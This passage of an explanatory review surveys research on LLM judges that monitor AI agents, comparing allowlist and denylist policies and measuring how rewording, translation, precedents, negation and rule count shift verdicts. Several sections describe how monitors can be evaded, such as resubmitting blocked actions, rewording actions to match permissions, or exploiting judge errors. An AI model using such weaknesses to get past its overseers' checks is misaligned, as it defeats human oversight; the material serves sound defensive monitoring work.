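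Translation had a larger effect. ShieldAgent, one of the purpose-built guards, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% when the spacing changed. Some individual cases were much worse than the average. When one hotel request was in Turkish, another guard blocked 92% of the agent's steps, up from 12%, which would have made the agent almost unusable for a Turkish speaker with that request. Among general-purpose models, the mid-sized open ones tended to block more harmless steps after translation, and only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed significantly more attacks.

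The most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, never changed a verdict when the request was translated or reworded in English, or when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed it. On this benchmark, the record of the agent's steps was apparently enough for the model to reach its verdicts. Ignoring the request protects a judge from odd wording in it, but also prevents the judge from enforcing a policy under which the request determines what is allowed, which the security-testing agents in ScopeJudge required. The result also doesn't show how the same model would respond if the agent's own messages were reworded.

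Whether a rewording keeps the meaning depends on the policy too. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that a change of formatting may be irrelevant to a judge of factual accuracy but relevant to a judge of professionalism. If the shop's policy allows the agent to promise only confirmed delivery dates, then "by Friday" and "probably by Friday" are different acts, and a judge should treat them differently. (Rewording the policy itself, which *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests, raises separate questions.)

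### What rewording does to each list

All the guards in these studies are denylists, because they check for harm and pass everything else. A harmful act described in new words gets past a denylist if the description no longer seems to match any prohibition. To get past an allowlist, the description must seem to match a permission.

For accidental rewording, this difference favours the allowlist. An unusual description is more likely to lose a match than to create one, because a text can differ from a category in far more ways than it can resemble it. A lost match is a miss under a denylist and a false block under an allowlist. The results of Pinneri and Louizos fit this, since verdicts of "unsafe", which require a match, were fragile, while verdicts of "safe" hardly ever changed. If judges match permissions in the same way, rewording under an allowlist would mostly cause some of the shop's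 acceptable emails to be blocked. But this is an inference from denylists, and a judge that matches permissions too readily would behave differently.

An agent that keeps looking for a way through is a harder test. It doesn't need a typical rewording, only one that works. How hard that is depends on what the permission restricts:

| Permission | What a harmful action has to look like |
|---|---|
| Refund $100 or less on an order | A refund of at most $100 |
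| Email the customer on the order | Any email to that customer, whatever it contains |
| Help customers with their orders | Almost anything that involves an order |

The first permission works well because an agent can't change the amount of a refund by describing it differently. A harmful refund has to be cut to $100 to fit, so it does less harm, though the shop would still need to limit the total. The second restricts who receives the email but not what it contains, so it allows an email that reveals another customer's address. The third restricts very little. A $250 refund helps with an order, and so, on a generous reading, does a change of delivery address. A judge applying this permission has to decide whether the action seems reasonable, which is much the same question it would face under "Do not harm customers". The allowlist still blocks unlisted actions by default, but it loses its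 advantage because it now covers almost every action.

Each added permission also gives the judge another chance to let a harmful act through. Suppose a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly matching a harmful act to each permission, independently. With *m* permissions, the chance that at least one lets the act through is 1 − 0.99^*m*, which is 3% for three permissions and about 40% for fifty. If a denylist misses the same act 10% of the time, the allowlist is safer only if it has ten or fewer permissions. Adding prohibitions has the opposite effect, since each gives the judge another chance to catch the act. Real errors aren't independent, because a judge is most likely to stretch the permission closest to the act, so the true increase would be smaller. Still, a few precise permissions should resist rewording better than a long list of loose ones.

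A permission can also specify one feature of an action precisely but leave out the feature that makes it harmful. In one of Yang's pairs, an agent uploads files to a storage service that its organisation has approved. In the harmless case it uploads a finished program, and in the harmful case it uploads a collection of passwords to a part of the service that an attacker controls. An allowlist of destinations permits both uploads, and Yang writes that such a rule "licenses the attack". The organisation could instead permit the agent to "upload finished programs to the team's own folder". That rule excludes the passwords if the judge can see what is in the file and knows whose folder it is.

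## How reliably do LLM judges apply written rules?

A judge that follows a policy should return the same verdicts if someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning, and should change some verdicts if the meaning changes. Shihao Weng, Yang Feng and Xiaofei Xie tested both in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. They kept the record of the agent's actions fixed and changed only the policy, whereas the studies of reworded emails and requests changed the material that the judge evaluates.

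### Rewording the policy

The policy is a denylist of six actions, such as facilitating fraud, sharing user data beyond what the user had authorised, and taking a consequential action that the user hadn't verified. The judge reads a transcript of an agent's work and must answer "unsafe" if the agent did any of them. A language model rewrote this policy in five ways. The table shows how each rewrite changes a rule against sharing private information without verified authorisation.

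| Rewrite | What happens to the rule | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Active voice becomes passive | Yes |
| Synonyms | "Must not" becomes "is prohibited from" | Yes |
| Exceptions first | Sharing is acceptable once authorisation is verified; without it, sharing is a violation | Yes |
| Weaker wording | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" | No |
| Safe conditions first | The agent acts properly when it verifies authorisation before sharing; sharing without it is unsafe | Not quite |

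Three people checked whether the rewrites in the first three rows kept the original meaning. They compared each rewrite with the original on six points: how strong the obligation is, what behaviour it covers, which exceptions apply, who has to justify the action, what the verdict is in uncertain cases, and how serious a breach has to be. A rewrite passed only if all three agreed that all six points were unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the model redid the rest until they passed.

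A judge can also change its verdict when nothing has changed, because language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times, measured how often two runs disagreed, and subtracted this from the changes that followed a rewrite:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on identical reruns

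Each rewrite changed 7–9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but 6.8% changed on identical reruns, so the equivalent rewrites accounted for only about 1 percentage point. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed its verdict on a rerun, so nearly all the changes after a rewrite came from the rewording.

The transcripts came from two public benchmarks with human safety labels, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500. The other three small judges and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol each judged between 200 and 300.

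| Judge | Changed on identical reruns | Excess: sentence structure | Excess: synonyms | Excess: exceptions first | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
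| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 6.4–9.1% of verdicts beyond the rerun rate in three of the four small judges. In one transcript, an agent republished an article from a public health website, which human labellers marked as safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged it safe in all three runs with the original policy. When the exception about authorisation came first, it answered "unsafe" because the agent hadn't verified that it was authorised to use the article.

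A changed verdict is sometimes more accurate. In another transcript, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request, and the judge called the refusal unsafe on every run until the exceptions were moved to the front.

The size of the effect depends on the policy and on when the test is run. Under a second policy with a different structure, GPT-5.4-mini went from the steadiest of the small judges to the least steady, as its excess over all equivalent rewrites rose from 1.1% to 6.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5's excess fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. When Weng and colleagues later repeated the original test, Gemini 3 Flash's excess from restructured sentences had fallen from 10.4% to about 2%, possibly because Google had updated the model. A team therefore can't rely on published figures and needs to test its judge on its own policy more than once.

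Gemini 3 Flash also often returned replies that the software couldn't read. Counting these as changed verdicts raises its excess over all equivalent rewrites from 7.6% to 26.6%. A monitor that uses such a judge needs another default rule for actions that get no usable verdict.

The last column of the table shows the effect of deliberately changing the policy's meaning. The strict policy used absolute language and told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy covered the same six categories, but used phrases such as "clearly and significantly" and told the judge to lean towards "safe". Switching from strict to lenient therefore changed both the threshold and the default for doubtful cases. It changed 32–71% of the small judges' verdicts, and 397 of the 398 changes were from "unsafe" to "safe".

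This is good evidence that the judges took the policy into account, but they may have overreacted to it. ASSEBench's human labellers also applied a strict and a lenient standard, and their two labels differ on only about 10% of transcripts. Where the two labels agreed, the small judges still changed 30–68% of their verdicts between the two policies. The comparison is rough because the labellers weren't using these policies. But a team that softens its policy's wording could make its monitor far more lenient than it meant to.

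GPT-5.6 Sol did best. Equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than identical reruns did, and when a rule went from strict to lenient, every verdict that changed did so in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", because 31% of its verdict changes were on clear cases under equivalent wording. (For the small judges, this share was 18–43%.) The rating seems harsh, since chance could account for all of those changes. Even chance changes are a problem for a monitor, however, because if a verdict can change on a rerun, an agent can sometimes get a blocked action approved by resubmitting it.

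### Safe conditions first

One rewrite states safe conditions before unsafe ones, and it is the most relevant to the choice between a denylist and an allowlist. When it changed a verdict by GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, the change was usually towards "safe".

This rewrite can change the default rule. Suppose a transcript shows that an agent shared a customer's address but doesn't show whether it had verified the authorisation. Two policies could both be reasonable summaries of the rule:

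- Unsafe if the agent shared without verification; otherwise safe.
- Safe if the agent verified before sharing; otherwise unsafe.

A denylist rule and its allowlist counterpart give the same verdict whenever the transcript shows what happened. When the transcript is unclear, the denylist returns "safe" and the allowlist returns "unsafe". If the rule is rewritten to state both conditions without an "otherwise", the judge has to choose the default verdict, and the order of the sentences may influence its choice.

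These judges became more lenient when the policy opened with permissions, although one might expect such a policy to make them stricter, as an allowlist would. Perhaps they compared the transcript with the safe description first and accepted a partial match. If so, a list of permissions works as an allowlist for an LLM judge only if it also explicitly forbids everything else. Some small models lean towards "safe" on their own. *LPG* (2026), a study of guard models, found that three of them mostly defaulted to "safe" without a policy.

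The evidence for the shift is suggestive at best. Two of the three results were only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.039 and 0.049). GPT-5.4-mini had the clearest shift, but its verdicts changed hardly more often than on identical reruns. Humans had also labelled about two thirds of the transcripts "unsafe", so there were probably more "unsafe" verdicts to change, and even random changes would have tended towards "safe". However, when Weng and colleagues added irrelevant notes to the policy, such as a version number and a review date, 35 of the 43 changes on transcripts from ASSEBench went towards "unsafe", even though unsafe cases were the majority there too. So wording probably does push verdicts in both directions.

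This rewrite is also hard to distinguish from "exceptions first", since both examples in the table begin with the acceptable case. Weng and colleagues treat moving an exception as keeping the policy's meaning the same, because the order of clauses doesn't imply priority. A lawyer would probably agree, but the LLM judges didn't always treat the order as irrelevant.

### Checking a judge against people

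An LLM judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained models to pose as customers of a simulated flight-booking agent and provoke it into breaking its rules. Programs checked 16 of the agent's 20 rules, and an LLM judge helped check the other four. The judge saw one rule at a time, with the relevant part of the conversation and the evidence from the agent's tools.

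Two of the researchers then labelled 208 of these cases by hand. They disagreed on only one, so the rules were clear enough for people to apply. The judge agreed with them on 39.6% of the other 207, barely better than chance given how often each reported violations. The judge reported violations in 77% of the cases, and the researchers did in 20%. It missed 4 of the 42 real violations and wrongly reported violations in 121 of the 165 cases that had none.

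| Rule | Share of the judge's reported violations that people confirmed |
|---|---|
| Mention premium options when available | 65% |
| Never reveal internal pricing codes | 18% |
| Suggest a round trip when a return is plausible | 12% |
| Get explicit confirmation before booking, holding, changing or cancelling | 0% |

The last rule was the most serious of the four. The agent almost never booked or changed anything, so there was rarely an action to confirm. The judge seems to have noticed that a confirmation was missing but overlooked the condition that requires it. Hart's doubtful cases don't explain this, because the two people agreed easily.

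Before the labelling, Mishra and colleagues had checked only whether the judge agreed with itself, which it did more than 90% of the time. They also rewarded the simulated customers during training, partly for violations that the judge reported. With one training method, reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked the agent's actual bookings and changes verified none of them. A model rewarded according to a judge's verdicts can thus learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Here the result was false alarms, but an agent that benefits from approval would have reason to look for actions that the judge wrongly approves.

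The study tested one judge on four rules, and its annotators were among its authors, so the result doesn't show that judges generally report too many violations. But it does show that a consistency check can miss over-reporting, which a team could find in its own judge by labelling a couple of hundred cases.

### One correct decision can lead to a wrong one

Yang's judge became more accurate when it could consult similar past cases with reliable verdicts. A judge's own recent decisions can make it less accurate. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small models that guard a user's private data. A larger model in the cloud sends requests, and the small model decides whether to carry out each one, skip it or ask the user.

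Each test session had ten requests. In one kind of task, the requests were to delete old files, and the seventh file was under a legal hold, so the guard should have kept it. The researchers compared two versions of the session that differed only in the third file, which was an ordinary file in one version and a look-alike in the other. The look-alike had been under a legal hold that the legal department had since lifted, so the guard was right to delete it.

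All 13 models tested released the restricted item more often after the look-alike, though by very different amounts:

| Guard | Violations after an ordinary item | Violations after a permitted look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 84 of 1,536 | 813 of 1,536 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2 of 192 | 58 of 192 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 of 192 | 45 of 192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 1,536 | 17 of 1,536 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 of 1,536 | 4 of 1,536 |

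These figures are on the high side, because Tian and colleagues report each model at the setting where the effect was largest. For Seed-OSS-36B, the difference could be due to chance.

To find the cause, they edited the guard's history to show it skipping the look-alike. The guard then became more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. When they asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the models wrote "ALLOWED" before releasing the restricted item, so the models had misjudged the item rather than knowingly broken the rule. The exception had in effect spread to an item that resembled the one it covered. In its closing summary, one guard even wrote that the legal department had given permission for the restricted file, when the permission was for the other file.

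In the main tests, the guards had to infer the rule from the records because the prompt didn't state it, and their step-by-step reasoning was turned off. The results are therefore a poor guide to how judges perform with a written policy. But the effect also appeared in a simulated phone company where reasoning was turned on and an explicit rule forbade lifting a line's suspension after the contract had ended. All four models tested there broke the rule more often right after correctly lifting a similar suspension.

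A guard that refuses a request once may still grant it in a later session. When the researchers sent the same request in ten fresh sessions, the most affected guard released the restricted item at least once in about three quarters of cases. They measured this rate directly because the usual formula for repeated independent attempts overstates the risk when some items are harder to get released than others.

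The shop's judge needs a record of earlier refunds to stop a second $60 refund on the same order, but seeing that it approved the first may make it more likely to approve the second. A sensible compromise might be to show the judge the total already refunded but not its own past verdicts, although none of these studies tested that.

### Rules that say "not"

Most denylist entries contain "not" or an equivalent, so a judge that handles negation badly should do worse with a denylist. There is little evidence on this. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) notes that research on how models follow instructions has mostly concerned positive instructions, with comparatively little systematic study of negative constraints.

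Language models are less accurate on negated sentences. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were almost perfect on positive prompts, but all were significantly worse on negated ones. Negation changed the models' internal activity, but often not enough to change the answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy also differed greatly depending on whether a negation used a prefix or the word "not", even though the meaning was the same.

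*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tested models on ethical statements written in several grammatical forms. Open models disagreed with statements such as "They should NOT rob the store" 80% of the time, much more often than commercial models did. The study counts this as endorsing the robbery, but some of the models may have answered "no" to robbery and ignored the grammar of the question. Either way, a program that reads only the "no" will get the wrong verdict. A monitor can reduce this risk by asking whether an action is safe or unsafe, rather than whether the model agrees with a negated sentence.

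*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) found that models complied differently with the same requirement depending on whether it was worded as direct negation, complex negation, avoidance or exclusion. The study concerns models following an instruction themselves, whereas a judge has to decide whether someone else followed it.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a monitor's task. The researchers gave a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers to medical questions and a criterion for each, then reversed the criterion and kept the answer the same. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Even a perfect judge might not have reached 100%, because an answer that never mentions a drug's dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose".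 Some of the reversed criteria may also have been faulty, since another small model wrote them. But the judge did little better when the researchers kept the criterion and reversed the answer, changing its verdict as expected in 37.7% of cases. Its verdicts apparently depended too little on both the criterion and the answer.

A language model can misread "may" in a rule as "must". In *PolicyKG* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model sorted 443 rules from institutional policies into permissions, obligations and prohibitions. It was right 86.9% of the time overall but mistook 22 of the 75 permissions for obligations. A judge that made this mistake with "the agent may email the customer" could report the agent for not sending an email.

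Broader studies are more encouraging. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models' judgments about whether someone had broken a rule tracked human judgments and depended on both the rule's text and its purpose. Prompt wording significantly affected the results, but this pattern held. None of the studies in this group had a judge apply a negated and an affirmative version of the same policy to an agent's actions, so they can't show that prohibitions are harder for current judges to apply.

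### Longer lists

Policy length alone seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for judges trained to apply long policies. *DynaGuard* (2025) measured how many rules a policy could contain before a model's accuracy fell below 50%. The limit was 31 rules for a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters and 91 for a guard of the same size trained on custom policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that another trained guard of that size was 88.4% accurate on policies with 51 to 100 rules. It named exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.2% of those cases, about the same as its average over all lengths. However, the long and short policies also differed in content, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

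LLM judges make more mistakes with complicated rules. In one breakdown of errors, DynaGuard's largest guard was wrong on 60.7% of the cases involving rules with several clauses and on none of the cases involving long policies.

For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote three increasingly complex policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The first had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total. The third had about 33 rules and expressed everything in invented terms that the judge had to learn from the policy. The judge had to name every broken rule and no others. GPT-5.5 did this in 54.0% of cases with the first policy, 35.3% with the second and 12.9% with the third.

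These scores understate how accurately judges apply each rule, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A judge that is right about each rule with probability *p*, independently, gets all *n* right with probability *p*^*n*. A score of 54.0% on 16 rules then corresponds to about 96% accuracy per rule, and so does 35.3% on 29 rules. On this rough calculation, GPT-5.5's drop between the first two policies could come entirely from the larger number of rules. The invented terms did make each rule harder to apply, since the last score corresponds to about 94% per rule. A monitor that only blocks or passes has an easier task, because it only has to determine whether any rule is broken.

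Exceptions still caused most of the errors on the second policy for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. The guards in the precedent study made a similar mistake when they extended a permission to an item that only looked like the permitted one. This matters for allowlists too, because a conditional permission can fail in the same way.

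The order of the rules can also change a judge's verdicts. When *LPG* shuffled the rules, a model with 4 billion parameters gave consistent verdicts on about 80% of cases, or 89% when it reasoned before answering. Average accuracy barely changed, so a team that looked only at accuracy would not notice the inconsistency.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking a judge about one rule at a time helps most when rules interact. The table shows how often two judges in SafePyramid named exactly the right set of broken rules.

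| Judge | Policy | All rules at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Independent rules | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | With exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Invented terms | 12.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | With exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | Invented terms | 0.2% | 8.0% |

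Part of the gain comes from the researchers having already gathered the context relevant to each rule. For the policy with exceptions, a monitor would also have to make about 29 calls instead of one.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 apply the harder policies but made little difference on independent rules. Claude Opus 4.7's exact score on the policy with exceptions rose from 33.3% to 41.1% when it ran inside Claude Code, where it could work through the policy in steps.

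Another approach is to translate the policy into logical rules and use a language model only to supply the facts. *PL-Guard* (2026) found that making the translation more detailed reduced errors up to a point, then stopped helping. The recommended version took about 30 seconds per example, far too slow for a monitor like Uber's, which has to respond within a tenth of a second.

Tian and colleagues compared several ways to stop a correct decision from leading to a wrong one. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. This requires knowing the status in advance, though, and a system that already knows which files are under a legal hold could block their deletion without asking a language model. Having the same model check each release again in a fresh context worked for six of seven models, but it took an extra call and made the guards ask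 the user more often. Telling the guard to check each item's status worked in one of two tests.

The researchers got the best results by training eleven guards on the decisions of a model that the look-alikes hardly affected. The trained guards avoided violations in at least 99.9% of sessions after a look-alike and still released the permitted items. In two of the models, the improvement didn't carry over reliably to new kinds of task. The training examples also had to include correctly released look-alikes. Without them, training lowered one guard's share of sessions without a violation from 81.8% to 42.1%.

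Weng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that having several judges vote might reduce the effect of wording, since the judges in the policy-rewording study mostly changed their verdicts on different transcripts from one another.

Mishra and colleagues replaced their judge with programs for all four rules. The number of different rules that their best simulated customers got the agent to break fell from 12 to 11, and the ranking of the methods they compared stayed the same. A program can check the confirmation rule well, because the record shows whether a confirmation came before a booking or a change. The rule about suggesting a round trip is harder to check this way, because a program can't easily tell whether the customer was likely to want a flight home.

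## Which list works better when the same judge is given each?

To compare the two lists fairly, Pal and colleagues kept the judge (the model behind Uber's monitor) and the test cases the same and changed only the policy. The allowlist did much better, but most of its advantage comes from one decision about what counts as a violation.

### One judge, five policies

The judge was Alibaba's model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The test cases were messages to and from four agents, which handled office email and files, Slack, bank payments and travel bookings. Pal and colleagues took the agents' jobs from AgentDojo but didn't run its tools, so the judge saw only messages.

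Their benchmark has 2,076 messages written for these agents and 104 adapted from AgentHarm, a set of malicious requests. They set aside 180 that mix a proper request with an improper one and scored the judge on the other 2,000:

- 1,004 harmless messages within the agent's job, most of them written by Claude Opus 4.8.
- 500 attacks, such as a request to send a user's data to an unknown address. Most came from templates, because Claude refused to write them.
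- 496 out-of-scope messages, such as a trivia question, a poem from the banking agent, or a hotel booking sent to the banking agent.

The judge worked through the same messages under five policies:

- General description: a summary of what the agent does, with an instruction to label each message harmless, an attack or out of scope.
- Allowlist: the kinds of request and reply that are permitted for that agent.
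- Refined allowlist: the same list after Pal and colleagues had studied its errors and reworded entries that were too broad or unclear.
- Denylist: the kinds of request and reply that are forbidden.
- Both lists together.

| Policy | Accuracy | Misses | False blocks | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% |
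| Allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 96.8% | 83.3% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Denylist | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 87.2% | 14.5% |
| Both lists | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 99.2% | 96.8% |

The denylist did worse than the general description in every column. The judge caught more attacks when given only a rough description of a banking agent's purpose than when given a list of forbidden actions. Perhaps the list led the judge to check only for those actions, although the general prompt also explicitly told it to look for attacks and out-of-scope messages.

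The denylist's false blocks are harder to explain. One typical rule for the banking agent prohibited transfers to unauthorised accounts. A judge that is given only the message can't look up which accounts are authorised, so it may have blocked some ordinary payments.

### Requests outside the agent's job

Of the denylist's 488 misses, 424 were out-of-scope messages and 64 were attacks. The list described attacks, so no entry matched a hotel booking sent to a banking agent. An entry against "anything that isn't banking" would have caught the booking, but it would have turned the denylist into an allowlist.

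The ranking of the policies depends on whether an agent's owner wants such messages blocked. The published counts are detailed enough to work out accuracy in three ways:

| Policy | Out-of-scope messages count as violations | Out-of-scope messages left out | Out-of-scope messages count as acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 86% | 95% | 82% |
| Allowlist | 93% | 96% | 77% |
| Refined allowlist | 96% | 97% | 74% |
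| Denylist | 71% | 90% | 89% |
| Both lists | 95% | 94% | 72% |

The last column makes the denylist look better than it should, because 52 of the out-of-scope messages came from AgentHarm and very few banks want their agent to reply in verse. But for an owner who is happy for the agent to answer a trivia question, an allowlist is mostly a hindrance.

In the middle column, the allowlist's lead over the denylist shrinks to about 7 percentage points, and the general description does almost as well as the allowlist. On this evidence, an allowlist helps mainly by keeping an agent to its job. It also helps against attacks, but a capable judge recognises most of them without a list.

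Keeping an agent to its job may matter more when a monitor checks actions than it does in a chat. An off-topic answer is usually harmless, but an out-of-scope action can do harm that nobody thought to forbid, like the change of delivery address that got past the shop's denylist.

### Where the test favours the allowlist

Pal and colleagues labelled every message using the same allowlist they gave the judge. This removes from the test the main weakness of a real allowlist, which is that its author forgets things. If the travel agent's list had left out refunds for cancelled flights, the benchmark would have labelled a request for one as out of scope and counted the judge as correct for blocking it.

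The 3.6% false-block rate therefore measures only how often the judge misapplied the list. Pal and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that an allowlist used alone often blocks too much. If the refined allowlist omitted about 5% of customers' real, legitimate requests and the judge blocked all of those, the allowlist's false-block rate would match the denylist's 8.7%.

The allowlist also got a round of revision that the denylist didn't, so comparing first drafts is fairer. The allowlist's first draft still did better, missing 3.2% of attacks compared with the denylist's 12.8%, with less than half as many false blocks.

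Testing a list on the same messages used to revise it can inflate its score, so Pal and colleagues also ran a held-out check. They split the benchmark into three parts, scored the original list on one, and scored each revision on a part that hadn't been used to make it. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then to 96.7%. The first gain is too large to be chance, so the revision helped with messages it wasn't based on, but the second could easily be chance. The held-out messages weren't entirely new, though, because many of the benchmark's 2,076 messages came from the same templates and about 17% were repeats.

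Results varied by agent. Under the refined allowlist, the judge caught 98.4% of out-of-scope messages for the banking agent but 85.6% for the Slack agent. It wrongly blocked 6.4% of harmless banking messages but 0.8% of harmless travel messages.

Some messages match a list only in part. Pal and colleagues set aside 180 of these, including valid bookings followed by an instruction to send data somewhere else. A judge given an allowlist could pass such a message because part of it is permitted, or block it because the rest isn't. The judge blocked 92.2% of the 180. If the owner wanted these messages passed, the refined allowlist's false-block rate would rise from 3.6% to 17.1%, so the author of an allowlist should specify whether the whole message has to match.

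Knowing the list helps an attacker. In another test, several strong models tried to get past Uber's monitor, with retries allowed after a block. When the most capable attacker had the exact list of permitted requests, the monitor still blocked over 85% of its attacks, compared with at least 90% in every other set-up. The test didn't show the attackers at full strength, because they refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks. Pal and colleagues didn't report the same test for a denylist, so it is unclear which list becomes less effective when attackers know it.

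*Sapien* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls, which Uber's test didn't cover. The paper assumes that an attacker controls the agent completely and can make any call the policy permits. A plain allowlist of tools blocked 82.7–86.8% of 949 attacks from AgentDojo, depending on the model used. Finer rules that also depended on earlier calls blocked 93.2–95.2%. For most of the attacks that still got through, telling a harmful call from a harmless one required understanding what the call meant.

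### What the extra catches cost

Adding the denylist to the refined allowlist reduced misses from 47 to 20 but increased false blocks from 36 to 82. Overall accuracy fell by one point, and Pal and colleagues conclude that a denylist doesn't usefully complement an allowlist.

That conclusion depends on using accuracy, which weights a miss and a false block equally, and on a benchmark in which half of the messages are violations. In deployment, violations are probably much rarer, but each miss may do far more damage than a false block.

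One formula can take account of both. Let *p* be the share of messages that are violations, *m* the miss rate, *f* the false-block rate, and *C* the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false block. Measured in false blocks, the average cost per message is

cost = *p* × *m* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Adding a list pays if it saves more on the first term than it adds to the second:

*C* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (increase in *f* / reduction in *m*)

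In Uber's test, the denylist raised *f* by 4.6 points and lowered *m* by 2.7 points, an unrounded ratio of 1.69. If 1% of messages are violations, the break-even value of *C* is 99 × 1.69, or about 167. At that rate, the denylist would catch about 3 more violations and block about 450 more harmless messages in every 10,000. The estimate rests on differences of only 27 misses and 46 false blocks, so the true break-even could easily be half or double that value.

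For a banking agent that might send a customer's savings to a thief, a miss could well do more harm than 167 false blocks. If a miss only means that the agent writes a poem, the denylist isn't worth adding. Real traffic contains both attacks and harmless out-of-scope requests. Suppose half of the 1% are attacks and the rest are out-of-scope requests that do no more harm when missed than a false block does. The denylist is then worth adding only if missing an attack does at least about 410 times as much harm as a false block.

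A monitor's owner also has two options that don't involve a list. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, include them in their own cost formula: ignore the detector altogether, or treat everything as an intrusion. With 1% violations and all violations equally costly, Uber's figures give this:

| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 4 | No monitor |
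| About 4 to 167 | Refined allowlist |
| About 167 to 4,500 | Both lists |
| Above about 4,500 | Block everything |

The refined allowlist had fewer misses and fewer false blocks than the denylist, so the denylist alone is never the best choice here. An owner whose situation matches the last row should probably not deploy the agent, or should at least have a person check what it does.

### When violations are rare

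The break-even rises quickly as violations become rarer. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

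For a monitor, the same calculation gives the share of blocks that were justified:

justified share = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Axelsson considered a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms are false. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms are false. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% changes that share much less, so the false-alarm rate limits the detector. Studies of power stations and factories suggested to Axelsson that operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

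Uber's figures show the same pattern:

| Share of messages that are violations | Break-even cost of a miss, in false blocks | Justified blocks, refined allowlist | Justified blocks, both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 96% | 92% |
| 10% | 15 | 75% | 57% |
| 1% | 167 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1,700 | 2.6% | 1.2% |

The first row is close to the benchmark's mix. Even with that mix, adding the denylist is worthwhile if a miss is twice as bad as a false block. Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production. If those rates were exactly 1% and 2%, and 1% of cases were violations, about half of the blocks would be justified.

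Axelsson also provides a way to check whether a stricter detector is better, which is to compare it with one that raises extra alarms at random. If Uber's monitor had randomly blocked more of the messages it was letting through, until it had 46 more false blocks, it would have caught about 2 more violations. With the denylist it caught 27, so the denylist does help. Some of the gain may come from the judge being stricter, though. The denylist alone recognised few out-of-scope messages, yet adding it halved the number that the refined allowlist missed, from 32 to 16. A team might get a similar result by telling the judge to block in doubtful cases.

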